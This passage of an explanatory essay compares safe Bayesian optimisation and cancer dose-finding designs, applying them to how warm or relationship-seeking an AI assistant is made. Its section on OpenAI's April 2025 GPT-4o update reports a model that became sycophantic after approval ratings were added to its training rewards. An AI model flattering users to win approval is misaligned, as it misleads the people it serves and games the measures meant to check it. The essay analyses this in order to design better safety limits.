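All three algorithms limit the average response at a setting. If people's responses vary a lot, many of them may have a bad experience at a setting whose average is acceptable. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, instead limit the harm that each person actually experiences. They assume that average harm and its variability both grow with intensity. If $g$ is the strength of the effect, from 0 to 1, $c$ is the average harm at full strength, $\kappa$ measures the variability and $\tau$ is the limit, the setting has to satisfy

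$$g\left(c + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau,$$

which keeps each person's chance of exceeding the limit at or below $\delta$.

Suppose the average harm at full strength and the limit on harm are both 1, and $\kappa$ is 0.5. A rule that limits only average harm would allow full strength, at which about half of people might exceed the limit. With $\delta$ at 5%, Dragazis and Pacchiano's rule allows a strength of only 0.45. Since the experimenter doesn't know $c$, their algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of it and an optimistic estimate of the benefit. It needs no known-safe starting point other than zero, which is assumed to be safe.

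### A phase I trial as a search for a boundary

Seno, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation*, apply a Gaussian process to cancer trials. *Level-set estimation* means dividing settings into those where an unknown curve is above a threshold and those where it isn't. In a phase I trial, the curve is the DLT rate and the threshold is the target rate. If risk rises with dose, the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the boundary between the two groups. Because the model covers every dose in the range, the estimated boundary can fall between two tested doses, which could show investigators that they have chosen the wrong doses to test.

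The investigators start with the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) until two patients have had DLTs or the trial reaches the highest dose. They then fit a Gaussian process to the yes-or-no results. For each dose, they calculate $p$, the probability that its DLT rate is at or below the target, and give the next cohort the dose with the highest score,

$$p^r \times \min(p,\, 1-p).$$

The first factor penalises doses that are probably too toxic. The second is the chance of putting the dose in the wrong group, so it is highest for the doses investigators are least sure about. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 at one dose and 0.4 at the next dose up. Without the penalty ($r = 0$), both score 0.4. With $r = 1$, the scores are 0.24 and 0.16, so the next cohort gets the lower dose.

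Seno and colleagues give an example with five doses, a target of 0.30 and 36 patients. These were the values for the top three doses at the end.

| Dose | Probability of being at or below the target | Score with $r = 0$ | Score with $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

They selected dose 4. Two further rules protect patients during such a trial. Investigators can't skip a dose on the way up, and they can't give a dose with more than a 90% chance of exceeding the target.

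This is far less cautious than SafeOpt or M-SafeUCB. With $r = 1$, the score is highest for a dose with a 50% chance of being too toxic. Investigators would have to set $r$ at 3 to move that peak to EWOC's 25%, but Seno and colleagues tried no value above 1.25. They use the Gaussian process mainly to find the boundary quickly, and accept that some patients will get doses above it.

They compared the design with the CRM, BOIN and an earlier Gaussian-process design in 20 scenarios with five doses and up to 36 patients. With $r = 1$, the new design found the right dose most often in 16 scenarios. The CRM did best in the other four, where the right dose was always one of the two highest. Overdosing was possible in 16 of the 20 scenarios, and in 12 of those the new design gave the smallest share of patients a dose above the MTD. However, BOIN was usually the least likely to select too high a dose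 at the end. The scenarios came from an earlier paper on a different design, which makes the comparison fairer than many that inventors run on their own designs. But the team tested several values of $r$ on the same scenarios before recommending 1.

Seno and colleagues also prove that level-set estimation will eventually classify every dose correctly, to within a chosen margin. The proof covers a simpler version of the method, and they expect it to hold only approximately for the design they tested. With a margin of five percentage points and the noise parameter set to 1, the guarantee requires more than 4,600 participants even on favourable assumptions, far more than a phase I trial can enrol.

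## Does safe Bayesian optimisation stay safe when it is used on people?

The tests on people so far are encouraging but very small, and participants' safety depended largely on clinicians. Simulations and robot experiments provide more evidence about how the methods fail. They usually fail when the experimenter has assumed that responses change more gradually than they do, or that measurements are more reliable than they are.

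### A spinal cord stimulator tuned over ten weeks

In an early test, Sui and colleagues used StageOpt, which maps the safe region before it looks for the best setting, on one patient paralysed in all four limbs. A 32-channel electrode stimulated the patient's spinal cord while they practised gripping, and StageOpt chose which channels were active in each trial. It learned from comparisons between patterns instead of scores for how well each one worked.

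The patient completed 564 trials in ten weeks, and StageOpt never tried an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. After about 400, its patterns clearly worked better than the physicians' best choice.

This is a good result for one patient, but it leaves many questions unanswered. Sui and colleagues mention that bad stimulation is often painful and can harm rehabilitation, but say little about how they decided whether a pattern was safe. If the trials were independent, the true rate of unsafe trials could still be about 0.5%, even though none of the 564 was unsafe. The theory also assumes that the patient's responses stay the same, which is doubtful over ten weeks of rehabilitation.

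A bigger problem for anyone trying to learn an intensity is that StageOpt chose the pattern of stimulation but not its strength. The researchers searched for the best frequency and amplitude separately, trying every value in a narrow range. So the experiment doesn't show that StageOpt can safely find how strong a stimulus a person can take.

### Two patients who preferred less than the optimiser chose

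In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) varied something closer to a dose, the frequency of the stimulation pulses. Their two participants already had electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease. The researchers measured forearm stiffness with a robotic handle.

On the first visit, they tested frequencies from 10 to 185 Hz in steps of 5, which took about four hours. On the second visit, they tested four preset frequencies and then eight that a Bayesian optimiser picked, which took about two and a half hours. They also asked participants whether they preferred the current setting or the previous one, taking side effects into account.

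| Participant | Usual clinical frequency | Optimiser's choice | Participant's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 Hz | 155 Hz | 70 Hz |
| 2 | 150 Hz | 185 Hz | 89 Hz |

The optimiser chose the highest frequency that each participant had tolerated or the researchers had tested, because that reduced stiffness most. The participants preferred frequencies about half as high, which gave roughly 80% of the benefit. Louie and colleagues suspect the reason was side effects that the handle couldn't measure, such as changes in mood or trouble finding words. With two people and 11 comparisons each, the exact preferences are uncertain, but the gap is large. An AI system that optimised one convenient measure, such as time spent chatting, could also exceed what people want without crossing a safety limit.

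This was ordinary Bayesian optimisation, with no safe set. On the first visit, the researchers stopped any frequency that caused uncomfortable side effects and tested nothing higher. They gave the resulting limit to the optimiser. A specialist also programmed every frequency by hand and could switch the stimulation off. The participants' safety therefore came from the specialist and the limit found on the first visit.

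### When comfort falls faster than expected

Without that kind of help, a safe algorithm relies on its assumptions. In the earlier SafeOpt example, comfort was at least 2.0 at intensity 3, the limit was 0.5, and the experimenter assumed that comfort could fall by at most 1 point per unit of intensity. SafeOpt therefore treated every intensity up to 4.5 as safe.

Suppose comfort is exactly 2.0 at intensity 3 and really falls by 3 points per unit. At 4.5 it is

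$$2.0 - 3 \times 1.5 = -2.5,$$

which is 3 points below the limit. The last safe intensity was 3.5. Even if comfort at intensity 3 had been 2.6, the top of its confidence bounds, the person at 4.5 would have ended up 2.4 points below the limit. This could easily happen on the first trial above 3, because SafeOpt tends to choose the edge of the safe set.

In general, if $\ell$ is the lower bound on comfort at the starting point, $h$ the limit, $L$ the assumed slope and $L_{\text{true}}$ the real one, the violation at the edge is

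$$(\ell - h)\left(\frac{L_{\text{true}}}{L} - 1\right)$$

when comfort at the starting point equals its lower bound. So a more comfortable starting point makes the violation worse. The algorithm treats the extra comfort as permission to jump further.

The bad result wouldn't remove 4.5 from the safe set either. Sui and colleagues prove that StageOpt's safe set never shrinks, because the original lower bound at intensity 3 still justifies every level it did before. A very low rating would make the algorithm less likely to pick 4.5 again, but wouldn't rule it out. The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), by contrast, permanently eliminates a level after enough bad results.

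### Why the limits are hard to know

An engineer tuning a machine can sometimes work out the steepest possible slope from physics or a detailed simulation. Nobody has a comparable way to work out how quickly a person's comfort can fall as an assistant gets warmer. The experimenter could measure the slope by trying settings on both sides of the steepest part, but that means giving people the settings the algorithm is supposed to avoid.

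The algorithms also need a limit on the curve's *norm*, a single number that measures how much the curve varies, as judged by the kernel. The norm matters because it goes directly into the margin for error. In the formula that StageOpt uses, the multiplier on the standard deviation is

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)},$$

where $B$ is the limit on the norm, $R$ is the size of the noise, $\gamma_{t-1}$ measures how much the earlier trials could have revealed about the curve, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. If the experimenter sets $B$ at 1 when the true norm is 5, the margin is four standard deviations too narrow on each side.

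Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants for robots, controllers and automated deep brain stimulation. But in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no implementation that had kept the guarantee, because researchers had picked the multiplier by hand. A tighter formula for the multiplier now exists and worked well in simulations, but it still needs the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) wrote in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently can't derive a limit on the norm from the knowledge they usually have. In their simulations, a wrong limit led to significant safety violations.

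Other violations come from wrong assumptions about noise. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* reports a simulation in which standard safe optimisation crossed the safety limit when the noise grew with the setting and occasionally produced extreme values. The test was harsh, since the standard method assumed noise of 0.00001 while the real noise was typically about a fifth of the setting's value. Still, people's ratings could plausibly have noise that grows in this way. Most users might give a reserved assistant similar ratings but disagree strongly about an effusive one, which would make the ratings least reliable at the settings where mistakes do most harm.

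Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, also ran SafeOpt on simulated problems. When its model was correct, it rarely tried an unacceptable setting, but it explored so little that its final settings were no better than those from random search. When the model was wrong, SafeOpt tried more unacceptable settings and sometimes never left its starting region.

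### Estimating the limit, or doing without it

*PACSBO* (2024) explains that setting the limit on the norm too high makes the algorithm overcautious, while setting it too low makes it unsafe. It therefore estimates the norm from the results as they come in. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) develops this idea and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. However, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, point out that guarantees of this kind hold across a population of possible curves but do not cover the worst curve the experimenter might meet.

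Fiedler and colleagues avoid the norm altogether in an algorithm called LoSBO. It needs only the steepest slope $L$ and the largest possible measurement error $E$. After a rating of $y$ at setting $x$, a new setting $x'$ is safe if

$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge h.$$

Suppose someone rates their comfort at intensity 3 as 2.3, and the rating can't be wrong by more than 0.3. Their comfort is then at least 2.0, and if LoSBO assumes that comfort falls by at most 1 point per unit of intensity, it again treats everything up to 4.5 as safe. It would therefore make the same mistake as SafeOpt if comfort really fell by 3 points per unit. LoSBO also suits machines better than people, because a person's rating can be far off on a bad day. If the error could reach 2 points, a rating of 2.3 would show only that comfort was at least 0.3, and LoSBO could not count even intensity 3 as safe.

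Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm draws many random curves that fit the results so far, and treats a setting as safe only if every curve stays above the limit there. It needs neither a slope nor a norm. In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard theory required 21,338 curves, while a refined version needed 674 for its final bounds and 1,877 in total.

They tested the method on a real pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Starting from one pair of control settings they knew to be safe, they ran 20 trials and improved the balance without an unsafe trial. However, they had accepted a 10% chance of failure per trial, so their guarantee would have allowed an average of about two unsafe trials in 20. That is reasonable for a pendulum, but whether it is reasonable for people would depend on how bad an unsafe trial was.

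The guarantee also requires the true curve to come from the same source as the random curves. An experimenter who draws only gentle curves will again be surprised by a steep true curve. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of such mistakes to future work.

### When the ratings are noisy

Even with the right limits, an optimiser may learn very little if people's responses vary a lot from trial to trial. *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* (Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in psychiatric brain stimulation, where clinicians rely on noisy, subjective self-reports and may wait weeks between changes to the settings.

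*Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) tests how much noise the standard methods can handle. Its measure is the *effect size*, the average change a treatment causes divided by the standard deviation of single measurements. In 42 studies of brain stimulation and drugs, the average effect size was 0.42, and about a third of the studies reported less than 0.2. These figures include only statistically significant results, so typical effects are probably smaller.

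They then simulated patients with effect sizes from 0.1 to 0.6. An optimiser could vary the strength and length of the pulses, and had eight sessions of 150 trials to find the best combination. The score was the benefit at its final choice as a share of the best possible benefit. The researchers compared five rules for choosing the next setting.

All five rules scored above 0.8 when the effect size was greater than 0.3, but they became unreliable at smaller effect sizes. The best score was 0.7 at an effect size of 0.2 and 0.22 at 0.1, where only two rules beat random choice.

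Dastin-van Rijn and Widge blame most of this on the edges of the range. Settings there have tested neighbours on only one side, so the model's estimates stay most uncertain at the edges and the optimiser keeps returning to those settings. In a real patient, those trials would be mostly useless at the low end and unpleasant or harmful at the high end.

The modified method uses a kernel with no uncertainty at the edges of the range, so the optimiser gains nothing by testing them. It also stretches the range so that the safety boundary becomes an edge. At an effect size of 0.1, the method raised the best score from 0.22 to 0.70.

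The improvement is large, but the simulation suited the new method. The simulated benefit fell to zero at the lower edges and the safety boundary, and the new kernel builds in a fixed value at every edge. If the best setting had been at an edge, the method would have missed it. Edge sampling also accounted for only about 17% of the variation in scores.

More importantly, the researchers gave every optimiser the true safety boundary, which SafeOpt has to find for itself. The simulations therefore test whether the methods can find a good setting when the safe settings are already known.

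*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues, December 2025) reported a live test of the modified method in rats. The method adjusted the strength of stimulation over 775 trials per animal, within a range that the researchers had fixed. They also adapted it to find a best setting at the edge of that range. Reaction times fell in all six rats, by about as much as with the best standard setting. The method worked on noisy data from live animals, but choosing a separate strength for each rat had no clear advantage.

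With noise this large, an assistant would need a lot of ratings. Suppose users' warmth ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the best level is 0.15 points better than the next, an effect size of 0.1. By the usual formula, an experimenter would need about 1,570 ratings at each level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With an effect size of 0.3, they would need about 175 at each level. A company could collect that many ratings across many users, but few people would rate one assistant that many times.

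Noise also makes it slower to establish that a setting is safe. The earlier example of SafeOpt's shrinking steps assumed that repeated trials brought the lower bound to within 0.3 of true comfort at each new edge. With the same spread of ratings and a multiplier of 2, that would take about 100 ratings per edge if ratings at other settings didn't help. An experimenter who found this too slow would be tempted to narrow the margin by hand, which would void the safety guarantee.

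### Letting people reject a trial outright

Researchers have used comparisons to tune the gait of exoskeletons, wearable robots that help people walk. Menn and colleagues note that these studies gave people no way to reject a setting completely.

Their own method, CrashPBO, asks the person which trial in each pair was better and also lets them mark either as a *crash*. A crash can be a real failure or a trial that worked but that the person strongly disliked. The algorithm then records that the crashed setting lost to every acceptable setting, including any found later.

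Suppose a user has accepted warmth levels 1, 2 and 3, likes 3 best, and then tries 5 and hates it. From an ordinary comparison, the algorithm would record only that 3 beats 5, which would also be true if 5 were almost as good. With a crash report, it records that 5 lost to all three levels, so its estimate for 5 and nearby levels drops much further.

Menn and colleagues tested this on simulated problems where about half the possible settings were unacceptable. The effect depended on what the person compared each new trial with.

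| Each new trial is compared with | Crashes per trial, ordinary comparisons | Crashes per trial, CrashPBO |
|---|---|---|
| The best trial so far | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| The previous trial | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Another new trial | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The headline 63% reduction in crashes comes from the first row. In the last row the number fell by only a third, because ordinary comparisons caused fewer crashes there. Crash reports also led to slightly better final settings in all three cases.

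The researchers also tried CrashPBO on three robots. Three lab members each used 15 trials to tune a small quadcopter's backflip, starting from the same settings. They ended up with a small flip, a round one and a fast one, and each person had two or three crashes. On a pendulum that had to swing itself upright, 4 of 20 attempts failed with CrashPBO and 8 of 20 with ordinary comparisons. With an added weight, 6 and 8 failed. On a self-balancing robot, the person used the crash button to reject turns that were too slow, so people can also use the button to report that a setting is too weak.

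CrashPBO does not guarantee safety. It never rules out a setting completely, and it learns that one is unacceptable only after somebody has tried it. In these experiments people were judging robots, so a bad trial required little more than a reset. They also gave consistent answers, and Menn and colleagues say the method still needs to be tested with less reliable answers. With an AI assistant, the users who had the worst experiences might leave without reporting a crash, and the algorithm would learn nothing from them.

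## What should count as going too far when the aim is to find what people want?

Most of the designs so far are meant to find the highest level people can tolerate, but the level people like may be lower, as it was for the two brain stimulation patients. To find that level, the experimenter has to record benefit as well as harm and decide how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit.

### Adding liking to the running example

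Suppose the experimenter also asks each person whether they liked the assistant. A level earns 60 points for each person who liked it and 40 for each person who had no overshoot event, so its average score is

$$60 \times \text{liking rate} + 40 \times (1 - \text{overshoot rate}).$$

The liking rates are also invented.

| Warmth level | Liking rate | Overshoot rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 62 |
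| 2 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 73 |
| 3 (MTD) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 37 |

Level 2 has the highest average score, although level 3 is the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and more people like it. For every 100 people moved from level 2 to level 3, five more like the assistant, which adds three points to the average score, but 15 more find it too much, which subtracts six.

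Level 2 scores highest as long as liking gets between about 29 and 75 of the 100 points, so the result doesn't depend on the exact weights. Level 3 scores highest only if one more person liking the assistant is worth more than three overshoot events.

The difference would be much harder to measure than to calculate. If liking and overshoot are independent, an experimenter would need about 1,850 people at each level for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of three points. A clinical trial couldn't enrol that many, but a company with millions of users could.

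### How cancer researchers came to measure benefit

Cancer researchers have faced the same problem with drugs. Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Current issues in dose-finding designs* that investigators who count only toxicity will find a maximum tolerated dose (MTD) even for a useless drug. If the drug has no effect on the tumour but harms more patients as the dose rises, they will recommend a dose that does harm and no good. If it has no effect at all, they will recommend the highest dose. With a target toxicity rate of 30%, the continual reassessment method (CRM) also ranks a dose that is toxic to 40% of patients above one that is toxic to 1%, which makes sense only if benefit rises with dose.

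Many newer cancer drugs act on a particular molecular pathway, and a dose below the MTD may work about as well with fewer side effects. Patients may take these drugs for months or years, so even mild but persistent diarrhoea can make them stop. Yet companies have often used the MTD, or the highest dose they tested, in their final trials. The FDA warns that the approved dose may then be "unnecessarily high".

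Doctors had already reached this conclusion about capecitabine, a chemotherapy drug that the FDA approved in 1998 at 1,250 mg per square metre twice a day. Thall and colleagues cite a survey published in 2022 in which 41% of oncologists who prescribed it for breast or gastrointestinal cancer said they regularly started patients on a lower dose. In December 2022, Project Renewal, an FDA programme that updates the labels of older cancer drugs, added a starting dose of 1,000 mg per square metre for metastatic breast cancer to capecitabine's label.

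Project Optimus is meant to settle such questions before approval. In the resulting guidance, the FDA asks companies to compare several doses and recommends assigning patients to them at random. Each group should be large enough to assess safety and the effect on the tumour, but the trial doesn't have to prove that one dose is better. The FDA also suggests that companies consider hiding the dose from patients and investigators, who might assume that a higher dose works better. It wants companies to compare serious side effects at each dose, as well as how many patients interrupt, reduce or stop treatment. An assistant's designers could similarly count how many users turn the warmth down, take a break or leave.

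Kirk and colleagues' experiment with five versions of a language model looks more like this kind of trial than like dose escalation. If nobody yet knows whether the top level is safe, an experimenter could escalate first and then randomise among the levels that passed.

### Choosing the weights

A phase I–II trial uses both benefit and toxicity to choose doses. The 60 and 40 points in the running example come from a scoring system for such trials that covers the four possible outcomes for a patient. *A seamless dose-optimization design for monotherapy and combination therapy* (Takeda and Kojima, 2026) also uses this system.

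| | No toxicity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug works** | 100 | 60 |
| **Drug doesn't work** | 40 | 0 |

The best outcome scores 100 and the worst scores 0, and clinicians choose scores in between for the other two. At the end of the trial, investigators estimate the MTD, rule out every dose above it and pick the remaining dose with the highest average score. In the running example, they would rule out levels 4 and 5 and choose level 2. When Takeda and Kojima tried other scores in their simulations, the share of trials that found the right dose changed little.

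People can reasonably disagree about the scores. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2024), in *Risk–benefit trade-offs and precision utilities in phase I-II clinical trials*, describe older patients with advanced breast cancer who preferred a less toxic treatment even if it controlled the disease for less time. Msaouel and colleagues see this subjectivity as an advantage because the scores let everyone examine the value judgement. They suggest repeating the calculation with several sets of scores to see whether the best dose changes.

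Clinicians may also give answers that don't match what they want. Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, describe planning a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They asked the clinical team for three equally desirable combinations of benefit and toxicity, then drew a curve through them. But when the team saw other pairs of points on the curve, it strongly preferred one point to the other. Scores for the four outcomes failed the same check.

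The designer of an assistant could run this check too. Under the 60 and 40 weights, a level that 50% of people like and nobody finds too much scores 70, the same as a level that 90% like and 60% find too much. If the designer would never release the second level, the scoring system is wrong.

Hall and colleagues attribute part of the problem to uncertainty. Suppose clinicians can choose between a dose that certainly helps 75% of patients and one that has an even chance of helping 50% or 100%. If toxicity is fixed and independent of benefit, both doses get the same four-outcome score, whatever numbers the clinicians supplied, but a cautious clinician would choose the certain 75%. This matters in a small trial because the rates at every dose are uncertain.

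They therefore turn to expected-utility theory, the mathematics of choosing between gambles. The experimenter might ask what guaranteed benefit rate would be as good as an even chance of 40% or 60%. An answer below 50% shows how much the clinicians dislike risk. Clinicians also name a reference point for benefit, usually the rate under current treatment, and another for toxicity, usually the target rate. In the simulations, a toxicity rate $p$ with reference point $r$ has the value

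$$(r-p)^{0.7} \text{ if } p \le r, \qquad -2(p-r)^{0.7} \text{ if } p > r,$$

before rescaling to run from 0 to 1. The 2 makes a loss count twice as much as a gain of the same size.

With a reference point of 0.30 in the running example, cutting the overshoot rate to 0.15 gains 0.27, while raising it to 0.45 loses 0.53. Each change moves the simple score by six points. If the reference point for liking is 50% and the other settings follow Hall and colleagues, the five levels score 52, 79, 72, 49 and 23 out of 100. Level 2 still has the highest score, and its lead over level 3 roughly doubles.

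Hall and colleagues compared the new score with a four-outcome score in ten scenarios, with four doses and up to 45 patients. In one scenario, the third and fourth doses each helped 70% of patients, but toxicity was 23% at the third and 35% at the fourth. The new score led to the third dose in 46.9% of trials, compared with 27.9% for the older score. The older score usually led to the fourth dose, which was more toxic and no more effective.

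In another scenario, the new score found the best dose in 54.9% of trials and the older one in 29.2%. The difference is less important than its size suggests, because the top two doses had values of 0.65 and 0.64 on the older score, so the usual mistake of choosing the wrong one made little difference by that measure. The older score did better when benefit was almost flat across doses and the lowest dose was best, finding it in 39.1% of trials compared with 31.0% for the new score.

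### Keeping the safety limit separate

Hall and colleagues would also like to replace separate safety limits with the score itself. This is risky because enough benefit can then outweigh almost any harm. In one of their scenarios, the highest dose helped 90% of patients and caused dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) in 51%. It still passed, because they had set the minimum score to match a dose with 50% benefit and 35% toxicity.

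An assistant could go wrong in the same way. In the running example, a level that 95% of people liked and 50% found too much would score 77 and beat level 2. An experimenter with a separate limit on overshoot could reject that level however popular it was.

In *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding*, Mukherjee, Takeda and Wason (2026) keep the limits separate for this reason. They simulated trials of two drugs given together, with four doses of each and 36 patients. In one scenario, every combination was toxic to more than 35% of patients, so the right answer was to recommend none. They ran 5,000 trials with each of three designs: a fixed rule derived from 3+3, a design that fits curves for benefit and toxicity, and a version of the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) that also scores benefit.

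| Design | Trials that correctly recommended no dose | Trials that found the best combination in the other five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 94.5% | 0.7% to 20.2% |
| Fitted curves | 39.1% | 0.9% to 53.1% |
| BOIN with benefit scores | 18.4% | 3.1% to 26.7% |

In more than four out of five trials with the BOIN version, the recommended combination was too toxic. One likely reason is that investigators reject a combination for toxicity only if there is more than a 90% chance that its toxicity rate exceeds 35%. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, two DLTs in three patients put that chance at 87%, so the combination stays available. Under the fixed rule, investigators compare the observed 67% directly with the limit.

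The fixed rule's caution was a drawback in two other scenarios, where it led to no recommendation in 16.5% and 18.7% of trials even though acceptable combinations existed.

The low figures in the last column partly reflect how hard the task was, because many of the 16 combinations had nearly equal scores. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated that even if investigators had known in advance which combinations were acceptable and divided the patients evenly among them, they would have found the best one in only 12% to 34% of trials in the four scenarios where the comparison made sense.

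An experimenter working on an AI system also needs the option of rejecting every level tested. If the experiment can end only by picking one of five levels of warmth, the experimenter will have to pick a harmful one when all five are harmful.

### A target rate that fits the harm

The target rate of 0.30 in the running example comes from cancer medicine, where patients accepted serious side effects because they had a deadly disease and few effective alternatives. The FDA now advises that the acceptable rate depends on factors including the drug, the disease and the stage of development. A person who finds an assistant too warm can usually have a cooler one without giving anything up, which is a reason to set a lower target. If the target were 0.15, the MTD would be level 2, and at 0.05 it would be level 1.

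An overshoot rate of about 30% may still be reasonable if overshoot means brief, mild discomfort. It would be indefensible if overshoot meant a panic attack or a ruinous decision that the assistant had encouraged. For harms that serious, the experimenter might want a rate below 1%, and a small trial can't show that the rate is that low.

If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ people all avoid the event is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, the experimenter needs enough people without an event to bring that chance down to 5%:

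$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Rate to rule out | People needed, with no events among them |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A cohort of three with no events rules out only rates above about 63%. Even a trial of 30 people would have a 74% chance of missing a harm that affects 1% of users. If one event occurred, the experimenter would need about 470 people in total to rule out a rate of 1%.

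A harm that affects a small percentage of users can also affect many people when a product is popular. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. A harm that affected 1% of them would affect five million people.

An experimenter could set separate limits for two endpoints, such as 30% for mild discomfort and 1% for serious distress, and accept only levels that stay within both. Small cohorts could screen for discomfort, and the trial could then expand in stages to look for the rarer harm. This would expose more people as the evidence improved, but the first few hundred would still face an unmeasured risk of serious distress.

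### How users approved the GPT-4o update

The problem with OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 was what the company measured and what it allowed to stop a launch. It had enough users, far more than any clinical trial has patients.

In its small test on users, OpenAI tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers users chose, and patterns of use. These looked good, as did the company's automated tests. OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but that work wasn't part of the release process.

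Some testers were uneasy, but the company launched because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers had no agreed measure or threshold to support them, so their doubts were easy to override.

The user ratings were also a poor check on this update, because a model trained partly to earn approval was likely to do well in a test that counted approval. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals used in training. It believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

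Asking users whether the model had gone too far might not have helped much either. Someone who enjoys having a bad plan praised may see nothing wrong with the praise. In a drug trial, clinicians grade side effects against a written standard, so they can record a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) even if the patient doesn't object. An overshoot event for flattery would also need an outside judge, perhaps a reviewer who checks how often the assistant endorses a plainly harmful decision.

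After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality flaws, even when user tests looked good and the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. This comes close to the separate safety limit used in drug trials. However, the company didn't specify what rate of sycophancy would stop a release, so the decision could again depend on an argument in a meeting.

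In its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, since people can come to like a model less as they use it. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of benefit, and weighting it more heavily would not stop a harmful model that people stayed happy with.

### Scores, choices and complaints

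The experimenter also has to decide how to ask people what they like. Asking for a score is the most direct way, and it can show whether a level is acceptable as well as whether it is better than another. But people use scales differently, and one person's idea of a 7 can change during an experiment. Asking people to choose between two levels avoids the scale, but someone can prefer one level to another and hate both, as the earlier StageOpt example showed. People's choices can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

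In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), Ou, Mayer and colleagues compared these methods in a study of 360 people that they wrote up in 2022. Participants helped a Bayesian optimiser either summarise news articles or adjust the colours of photographs. Each person gave feedback in one of six ways and, after at least four rounds, could stop when satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

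People who rated one result at a time needed more rounds than people who chose between two. The researchers recommend showing several results at once and letting people rank them, allowing ties and larger gaps between results that differ more. In the photograph task, this led to higher estimated satisfaction than any other method. The evidence from the news task was mixed. The researchers also had to use different optimisers for different kinds of feedback, which may explain some of the differences.

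Participants could also answer "I don't know". When ranking several results, they chose this more often if they couldn't declare a tie. An experimenter who forces a choice may therefore record a preference that the person doesn't have. With an assistant, people would also have to remember several conversations to rank them, which is harder than comparing photographs on a screen.

Time spent with the assistant is easy to measure but hard to interpret. It reflects *wanting*, the drive to have an experience again, more than *liking*, the pleasure the experience gives. People can want an experience without liking it, so heavy use is weak evidence that a level is pleasant.

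Complaints are better suited to detecting harm. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up can reward mere agreement. But many unhappy people never complain. Suppose only a third of the people who find the assistant too warm say so. The true overshoot rates in the running example then appear as 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Level 5 now looks closest to the target of 0.30, so an experimenter using BOIN would keep moving up until everyone had the level that 60% of people find too much.

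The experimenter can avoid much of this error by asking every participant the same yes-or-no question after a fixed period and following up with those who don't reply. If someone has stopped using the assistant and can't be reached, the cautious choice is to record an overshoot event for that person.

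## What if harm is delayed, or does not rise steadily with intensity?

A follow-up question can detect only harm that has already happened. Dose-finding designs assume that harm appears while investigators are watching, and most also assume monotonicity, meaning that the risk of harm never falls as intensity rises. The FDA warned about both assumptions when it assessed the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN). The best evidence on whether they would hold for a warm assistant comes from Kirk and colleagues, who followed people for four weeks instead of one conversation.

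### Four weeks with a warmer or cooler model

The researchers wanted to control how strongly a language model sought a relationship with its user. At the warm end, the model joked, described feelings, claimed lived experience and acted as if it cared about the user. At the cold end, it behaved like a formal tool.

To build this control, they collected nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. They used these to train the steering vector $v$, so that adding it to the model's internal activity $h$ made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. During a conversation, the model ran on

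$$h + \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ is the setting. The five groups had $\lambda$ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model (Llama 3.1 70B) behaved as it normally does.

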